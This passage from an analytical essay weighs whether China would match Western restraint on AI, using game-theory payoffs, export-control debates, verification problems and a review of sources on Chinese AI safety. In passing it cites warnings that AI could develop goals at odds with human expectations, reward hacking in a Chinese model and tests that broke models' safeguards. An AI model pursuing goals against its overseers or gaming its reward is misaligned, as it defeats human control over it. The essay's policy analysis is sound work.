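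In the assurance game, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2 because governments fear that the winner might lose control of what it builds. A government's best choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the government races.

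Two frightened governments that distrust each other will therefore race, just as two reckless ones would. Fear alone would make them hold back only if it lowered the value of a race between them below 0, which is the value in this example of holding back while the other races.

The two governments may also have different preferences. If China would hold back given enough assurance that the United States would too, but the United States would race regardless, China would have no reason to hold back either. An American observer would then see China racing and conclude that claim 5 was right.

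### Which game do they think they are in?

The best test would be a real American slowdown that Beijing could observe. China's laboratories would use the time to catch up if China saw a prisoner's dilemma, but if it saw an assurance game, it would slow down too, or at least offer to. Without such a test, the most useful evidence is what a government is willing to do. A government that wants assurance has good reason to fund ways of checking on its rival, open some of its own laboratories to inspection and offer restraint on the condition that its rival does the same, while one that intends to race regardless will welcome its rival's promises and avoid inspectors.

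American leaders mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. In September, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

Some Chinese commentators describe an assurance game. Experts quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) argued that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the technology's risks. If Beijing believed that, racing while the West held back would be worth much less to it. But the article was a call for Americans to compete less hard, published in Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, so it may not reflect what Beijing believes.

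China's choices look more like racing. Lee points out that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed AI risks and called for stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology in response, but did not call for slower development. Lee also found little sign of support for restraint in the Chinese military's published doctrine. On 16 November 2026, an article in the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development either. Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the forum writer jacquesthibs (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

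The best example is Gao Wen, the government adviser who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen. He already knew about the dangers of AGI, having co-written the 2021 article on them, but at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 he rejected American calls for a slowdown. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that he said "Development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

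China may also have had different priorities in AI. The Wire China argued that the country did not appear to be racing towards AGI, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributed its developers' other priorities to shortages in the industry and to Beijing's policies. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible sees less to gain from racing alone, but it also sees less danger in a race, so it has little reason to make concessions for a truce. This account may be going out of date. By November 2026, Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

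On balance, both governments seem to think they are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is stronger for Washington, whose leaders openly describe what they would gain by winning, than for Beijing, which says less about how it would rank the outcomes.

### The case for pressure

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the most detailed case that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote the essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used a model to build a biological weapon. But he thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States and see safety talks as a way to get technology they need to catch up.

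His evidence begins with the 2024 talks in Geneva. He writes that the Americans sent leading technical experts to explain the risks the two countries shared, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the American side also relied on generalists, from the State Department and the National Security Council. Both accounts agree that China's foreign ministry led its delegation. A government that wanted a technical agreement would have sent more people who understood the technology.

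McGuire also cites China's attitude to arms control. He says Beijing has long refused substantive limits on its weapons and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it makes. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire argues that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but within nine months of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

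He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen chip controls and hope that China keeps its side of a bargain, or wait for an AI disaster to frighten everyone. He prefers the third, "maximum pressure" combined with a dialogue restricted to safety. He estimates that closing the gaps in the chip controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, because Chinese companies will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American ones this year. China would then have reason to accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the Americans.

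This is a coherent answer to the prisoner's dilemma, since it tries to change the payoffs instead of relying on trust. The controls certainly hurt Chinese laboratories. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren 2026) quotes two journalists who toured Chinese AI laboratories in May and heard nearly every researcher they met complain about scarce computing power. Like McGuire, Uren would tighten the controls while talking to Chinese regulators.

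The plan has two weak points. McGuire says an agreement under present conditions would be "impossible to verify", but he expects China to comply with a later one because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating. He does not explain how a better model would find a secret training run. The bigger problem is that a government with a two-year lead has less need to bargain. American officials who refuse limits when they are eight months ahead would probably be no more willing to accept them when they are two years ahead.

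The hotline precedent also supports McGuire's case less than it seems to. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September without first facing a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. But they have not agreed on anything like the test ban, which was the part of the precedent that involved restraint.

### What a freeze offers the side that trails

A joint freeze would leave the United States in first place and China in second, so the two would not value it equally. Suppose joint restraint is worth 2.5 to China in the assurance game instead of 3. China then does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above two thirds. If joint restraint is worth just 2 to China, racing does at least as well whatever the Americans do, so no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

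China has more to lose from a freeze if it expects to catch up soon. If it fears that the Americans are about to pull further ahead, a freeze would protect it, and McGuire's strategy relies on that fear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* thought the gap between Chinese and American models was already widening. Uren, though, cited a British and American evaluation that put Kimi K3 only about six months behind. Given this mixed evidence, Chinese officials could reasonably believe either that they are catching up or that they are not.

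The same lead limits what the West can do alone. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up once the Americans had given up their eight-month lead, so the slowdown could delay dangerous models by about eight months at most. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Getting that much time would require either a longer American lead or Chinese cooperation, and he proposes seeking both.

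### Chip controls and equal treatment

In his essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, and that democratic countries then agree on limits to the pace of development and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Chinese critics attacked this combination. China's commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

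Xiang has a point. If a country agrees to slow its AI development while its rival restricts its access to chips, it risks staying behind permanently. Anthropic made a similar point from the American side in May 2026, when it published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and crediting export controls with preserving their lead. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accused the company of holding such beliefs like a religion and ignoring evidence against them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy of slowing China's progress to the sweeping export controls of October 2022, long before any American company offered to slow its own development.

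Chinese experts who favour cooperation want Washington to change its attitude first. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that treating China only as a rival leaves less room for work on shared dangers, such as a victim mistaking an AI system's cyberattack for an act of war. Xiao proposes more expert dialogues, better communication about AI incidents, joint discussion of safety tests and confidence-building measures for military AI. These proposals are sensible, but none would slow anyone's AI development. Alvin Graylin's Chinese contacts wanted Washington to let China have more computing power, but they too offered no limits in exchange.

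It is hard to know how much of the Chinese opposition is about chips and how much is about slowing down at all. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) compares China's reactions to two sets of statements. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. The Chinese press covered some of this, but the government did not respond. It reacted within days to Amodei's September essay, which also criticised the Communist Party and asked for tighter controls, and the official attacks dealt overwhelmingly with what he had written about China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were mostly sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it outright, and some influential people privately expressed interest in the idea.

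That is decent evidence that the September outburst was not a considered answer on pacing. However, silence in July was not consent, and a government may ignore a proposal because it seems unlikely to happen. According to Faisal, Gao objected in December that concerns should not hold back development. Removing the chip controls from Amodei's plan would not have addressed that objection.

Even willing negotiators would struggle to trade chips for restraint. Washington can't recall chips once they are sold, but Beijing could quickly abandon a limit on the pace of AI development. Chinese negotiators would worry that Washington could resume its controls just as easily after Chinese companies had lost a year of progress. A series of small exchanges would reduce the risk for both, but neither government appears to have proposed one. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety dialogue,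 and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

### Could anyone verify a halt?

Some advocates of restraint want it to be verifiable, so that it doesn't depend on trust. The 2023 pause letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and the IDAIS scientists later called for research on verification. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, argued that the scientists' proposals suited governments that distrust each other, because the proposals were unlikely to help China build weapons or reveal what Western models could do.

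The argument for verification is strong because it could work even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both governments agree to hold back, and each would catch the other cheating with probability *q*, early enough to resume racing. A cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3*q*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* is above one third. The agreement could therefore hold even if inspectors missed many violations, provided they caught the others in time. But if a few months' secret lead were decisive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner feared, catching a violation after a year would be too late.

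Nobody yet knows how to reach even that level. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) notes that companies have not agreed whether to limit a model's abilities, the amount of computing power, or how a company divides that power between serving customers and building new models. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may not be able to tell which of those two purposes they are used for. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies have asked for tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, which also suggests that the tools aren't ready.

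Amodei's proposed evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They could look at training methods and internal incidents as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun. But the access an American would need to detect cheating at DeepSeek, or a Chinese official at Anthropic, would also be ideal for stealing technology. Each country could use its own evaluators and exchange their reports, but then each would have to trust the other's evaluators.

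Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People who want a halt have to show that verification would remove that danger, and at present they can't.

### Who could carry out a deal?

Asia Society, a New York organisation that studies Asia, thinks the immediate obstacle is bureaucratic. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models have little authority, which rests mostly with people who can't test them. CAISI, the American testing centre, has the government's best general expertise in testing AI models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of his past work for Anthropic. The Department of Energy and its laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models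 for nuclear risks since 2024. Officials responsible for cybersecurity, intelligence, trade and diplomacy also want a say.

China has a similar problem. The regulator, the ministries, the security services and the armed forces all have an interest in frontier AI, but Asia Society finds that Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate its risks. If the two presidents agreed to limit how dangerous a model can be, they would need to settle who measures the danger before deciding how to respond to it.

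Fragmentation is a real obstacle, but probably easier to overcome than the others. Xi could give one agency the job, and an American president could do much the same with Congress's help. Fragmentation mostly explains why agreements between leaders take so long to carry out and achieve so little. Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one or two years to become a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. It doubts that an arms-control treaty is a suitable model, because private companies build frontier AI and have large commercial interests in it.

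The less pessimistic writers put their hopes in those narrow measures. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argued that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss. Shortly before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) similarly warned readers not to dismiss the two leaders either.

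Mutual restraint looks more promising in biology than in hacking. Both governments use cyberattacks and would be reluctant to reveal what their best tools can do, but neither wants a terrorist to make a pathogen. A contributor to ChinaFile saw "a small but genuine possibility" of an agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to put safeguards on models. A country would gain very little from racing alone here, by selling dangerous DNA without checks while the other screened orders. Screening at home would also give each country some protection even if the other did nothing.

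### Unilateral, conditional and verified restraint

"Would China match Western restraint?" has different answers depending on the kind of restraint.

Unilateral restraint means that a country or company holds back whatever others do. China has practised it when political control or public order was at stake, and its regulators have the power to extend it to dangerous models. Uren expects them to rein in very capable open-weight models eventually, because somebody will use one for a hack that embarrasses the Party. The October draft on exporting AI technology was only a small step in that direction. In the West, Anthropic made a commitment in September that *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes as the first by a laboratory to act without waiting for others, though it calls the measures modest. In January Amodei had still thought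 slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on. ABC News reported that Altman also slowed his company's development in September. These steps are too small and too recent to test China's response. But Z.ai's plan for a self-training model suggests that at least one Chinese company was not swayed by them, since Amodei wants speed limits precisely to prevent full self-improvement.

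Claim 5 is about conditional restraint, and Beijing has shown very little of it. The best example is still the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this "likely a class of one", because he can't think of another military use of AI that both countries would give up. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which would be a broader promise. As jacquesthibs noted, China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so for now this rests on the American account.

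Leicht and Singer think that Beijing's rejection of pacing reflects its rivalry with Washington and may not last, especially if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, and some of the people Sheehan and Zhuang spoke to already seem to be moving away from that rejection. But a change of position would help only if Beijing also believed that the Americans would hold back, and Trump has given it good reason to doubt that. Claim 5 is therefore probably right about a general slowdown in the next year or two, though it would be almost as accurate with the two countries reversed. It is probably wrong about cheap, narrow measures against biological misuse.

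Neither country has tried verified restraint. The September agreements contain no inspections, and Xiao's proposals go no further than joint discussion of testing. Either government could learn a good deal about the other by offering to open one data centre to foreign inspectors in exchange for the same access abroad. The offer would be hard to fake, and a refusal would also be informative.

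## How much of this can outsiders see?

Foreigners cannot inspect Chinese AI laboratories or listen to Politburo meetings. Most of what people abroad know about AI safety in China comes from a few organisations that read Chinese documents, talk to Chinese experts or test Chinese models.

### Who keeps the record

Concordia AI has the broadest coverage. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, published since 2023, cover technical papers, policy, diplomacy, company practice and experts' statements. The latest came out in July 2026. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers the same subjects and comes out about every two weeks.

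Concordia AI also takes part in the AI safety work it describes. Its founder, Brian Tse, shared the first report with other guests at the Bletchley summit. The organisation hosts forums, has run a fellowship for safety researchers, and has an advisory role on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which released the companies' commitments of December 2024. In its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI disclosed that it had no government funding but had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said the consulting was unrelated to the report.

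ChinAI is mostly the work of one professor, Jeffrey Ding. Readers vote on what he translates, and those who can afford it pay voluntarily. He has no obvious commercial interest in whether China ignored AI safety, but he has limited time. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he repeated his impression that CAICT's safety benchmark had shrunk and that its updates focused on hallucinations. He later found that he had missed its detailed tests of coding models, and ChinAI printed the correction. By then he had read about half of the 40-page report that described those tests.

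CSET at Georgetown and DigiChina at Stanford mainly translate and explain official texts. CSET publishes full translations of standards, with notes on the wording. DigiChina collects specialists' reactions to new policies and works with Stanford's AI institute on longer studies. One of these, *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, covers China's open-weight developers. Readers can use a good translation to check what a rule requires, but not whether anyone obeys it.

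The Carnegie Endowment's China team also talks to people inside the system and reads official texts closely. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Matt Sheehan warned that "loss of control" can refer to the state's control, human control or control of an industry, and that people across the system would quote Xi to advance their own goals. Several Carnegie researchers argue for more talks with Beijing, so they aren't detached observers either. Alex Colville of the China Media Project pointed out that two contributors to China's generative AI standard had also written a paper with Sheehan and Carnegie's Scott Singer. Such contacts give Carnegie information that isn't in the documents, but they may also make its researchers more sympathetic.

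Governments write the official accounts of their own meetings, so they include what suits them. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the day after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". China's short official account does not help establish whether Xi had agreed to any.

Companies likewise choose what to put in their technical papers and model cards, the documents that describe a new model. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model called alignment with human values the ultimate objective but did not discuss any safety benchmark tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported a method for reducing reward hacking in one of its models but did not say how it had measured success.

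Outsiders can at least run their own tests on an open-weight model. CAISI combined Z.ai's reported results for GLM-5.2 with its own evaluations, which it could not have done if Z.ai had kept the model private.

### What stays out of sight

Outsiders can see least of China's military and intelligence work. Concordia AI leaves autonomous weapons out of its reports, and outsiders can learn little from published doctrine about what the armed forces are building. If a Chinese intelligence agency had trained a model to break into foreign networks, it would be very unlikely to publish a model card. Outsiders therefore know most about the parts of the Chinese state that have reasons to discuss safety publicly.

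Outsiders also see little of companies' internal models and tests. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several ways a Chinese laboratory might handle a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and the rest of the world hears only rumours. This would look like restraint to observers abroad because the company would have released nothing, even if the state was using the model freely.

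Private discussion in the Party is even harder to judge. Gao Wen, who briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles for Party newspapers in late 2023 that mentioned the "extinction of humanity". Three years later he told an audience in Hong Kong that development was paramount. He may hold both views, but outsiders don't know which he stresses when he talks to officials.

Regulators do much of their work without announcing it. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast whose host spent two weeks in the country in July 2026, reported that companies are in touch with the CAC every week and sometimes every day. In 2023 officials delayed the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months while they wrote standards. This slowed China's own AI industry, though the standards dealt mostly with content. If officials privately told a company to delay a model because it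 could provide too much information about pathogens, or let it launch anyway, foreigners might never find out.

Some evidence disappears from the web, and Ding uses the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, every week. Other evidence is never written down because people expect censorship. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a blog post about two possible futures with advanced AI. He broke off his description of the better one, communism, because he worried that the post wouldn't get past the censors. Zhang (2026) translated the passage in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* and linked to an archived copy. If even someone praising communism cuts his post short, critics of the Party's AI policy presumably leave out much more.

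A lot of material is public but never reaches English readers. That July, Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub that speakers wanted to match well-known centres in London and Berkeley. Cognitive Revolution found no English coverage, only the university's announcement in Chinese. At an event around the World AI Conference, the podcast's host also saw a presentation on removing dangerous abilities from a model, but later found no paper about it online. Meanwhile, one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that compiles a daily summary of the American debate on AI safety.

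Foreigners probably underestimate how much safety research China does, because some material hasn't been translated. They probably also overestimate how careful the country is as a whole, because of military secrecy.

### What observers look for

Organisations that look for AI safety work in China will find some, because in a country of 1.4 billion people somebody has always written a paper or given a speech. Every issue of Concordia AI's newsletter therefore has something to report, but no fortnightly newsletter covers the laboratories that did nothing. Concordia AI does report unwelcome findings, including CAICT's low ranking for loss of control and the weak safeguards of Chinese coding models, so the bias is more in what gets attention than in how honestly the newsletter describes it.

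English-language events attract people used to foreigners, and English-language papers may leave out what matters most in China. Lingua Sinica traced Jack Clark's statement that China shares Western safety concerns to Shanghai AI Laboratory's English paper on its tests, so Clark was generalising from a document that foreigners could easily read.

Outsiders make the opposite mistake when they look for a Chinese copy of the Western safety movement. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum post, made it by searching that movement's Chinese forums, much like the forum writer who guessed in 2023 that the field had 10 to 20 people. The post was right that a remark in a Peking University paper does not prove that China's intellectuals are worried. But worried Chinese researchers need not resemble Western ones. A Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told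 Cognitive Revolution's host that colleagues did not swap estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and asked whether Americans did.

Security analysts look for threats. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with a chapter on how China's advanced AI threatens American national security, then assesses the current state of Chinese systems. A study organized this way can be accurate, but it is unlikely to say much about a Chinese safety test that went well.

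### What a count of papers can show

Optimists probably quote the rise in Chinese safety papers more than any other statistic, so Concordia AI's method for producing it matters. In 2024 it sorted the papers that met its criteria into subjects such as alignment, robustness and evaluation.

The amount of Chinese safety research found depends on the counting rules. Counting only work on large models and AI for science excludes many safety papers on smaller models, which is partly why interpretability looked so rare in China. Some of the research counted as Chinese was also done elsewhere. ByteDance was listed as a key group, although its relevant researchers were in the United States.

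The number of key groups also depends on Concordia AI's criteria. It fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in spring 2024 because Concordia AI had tightened them, even though interest was growing. By July 2026 there were 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, EconoTimes reported. With a fixed minimum of three papers, the number of groups will tend to rise whenever researchers publish more papers on all topics.

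The same problem affects the totals. Concordia AI's monthly count of safety papers rose by 58 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, from about 36 to 57. As a hypothetical example, if Chinese researchers had published 1,200 papers on large models in June 2025, safety papers would have made up 3 per cent of them. By April, the share would still have been 3 per cent if the field had grown to 1,900 papers a month, but 4.75 per cent if it had not grown.

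The host of Cognitive Revolution estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. That range is so wide that China could be level with them or far behind. It would be more informative to compare safety papers as a share of all Chinese and all American papers on the same kinds of model, using the same counting rules for both countries.

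Outsiders can't measure the share of its staff and computing power that a laboratory devotes to safety, and even a good ratio of safety papers to other papers would not reveal it. A senior vice-president of Ant Group claimed in 2023 that nearly 20 per cent of the company's large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but Concordia AI noted that nobody could independently verify this.

Sceptics' statistics also need careful reading. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported a SemiAnalysis study of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 models had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by launch. But Cognitive Revolution reported that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because the first counts models and the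 second counts companies. Counting models gives a minor variant from 2022 the same weight as this year's flagship, while counting companies gives a company full credit for publishing once. Neither figure includes tests that companies ran privately.

### How much rests on Concordia AI?

Much of the Western case that China is engaged with AI safety goes back to Concordia AI. The Cognitive Revolution episode made to answer people who say "but China" took its paper counts and much of its evidence on safeguards from the organisation. The host paid his own expenses, but Anthropic sponsored the episode. He also promised not to identify the people he met, so listeners can't check what they told him.

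These three sources also share experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Singer of Carnegie among its contributors, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

The table shows how some common claims would fare without Concordia AI.

| Claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones | Strong: tests by FAR.AI and CAISI, and CAICT's results for Chinese models |
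| Official guidance names catastrophic risks | Strong: TC260 publishes the texts |
| Eminent Chinese scientists are worried | Strong for those who signed the IDAIS statements, weak for the field as a whole |
| Chinese rules hold companies to account | Some: reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found stronger baseline accountability on some indicators |
| Chinese safety research is growing quickly | Some: many individual papers and the Tsinghua hub, but no separate count |
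| Safety against loss of control has stagnated | Little: the trend comes from Concordia AI's own tests |

FAR.AI is a useful check because it tried to break the models' safeguards itself. It found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. This matches Concordia AI's ranking. FAR.AI isn't a complete outsider, though, because its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines.

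The best-supported claims are about official texts and the weaknesses of Chinese models. Claims about trends have the weakest support, because Concordia AI is often the only organisation that has tracked them. A second organisation's count would help to check these claims, though the lack of one is no reason to think Concordia AI's count is dishonest.

### Checks for the next claim

A reader who comes across a new claim about China and AI safety can test it in a few minutes:

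1. Open the original document, or a full translation, and see whether it is a law, a standard, a draft or a speech.
2. Look for the hazard it names and what somebody must do about it.
3. Trace the claim to whoever first observed it. Five articles that cite one newsletter are one source.
4. Find out who pays that observer and what they were looking for.
5. Ask what any number is a share of, and whether anyone has counted the same thing in another country. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), one American, one Chinese and one European company failed.
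6. Ask whether outsiders would have heard if the opposite were true. They would probably notice if a Chinese company published a dangerous model, but not if it quietly decided against training one.
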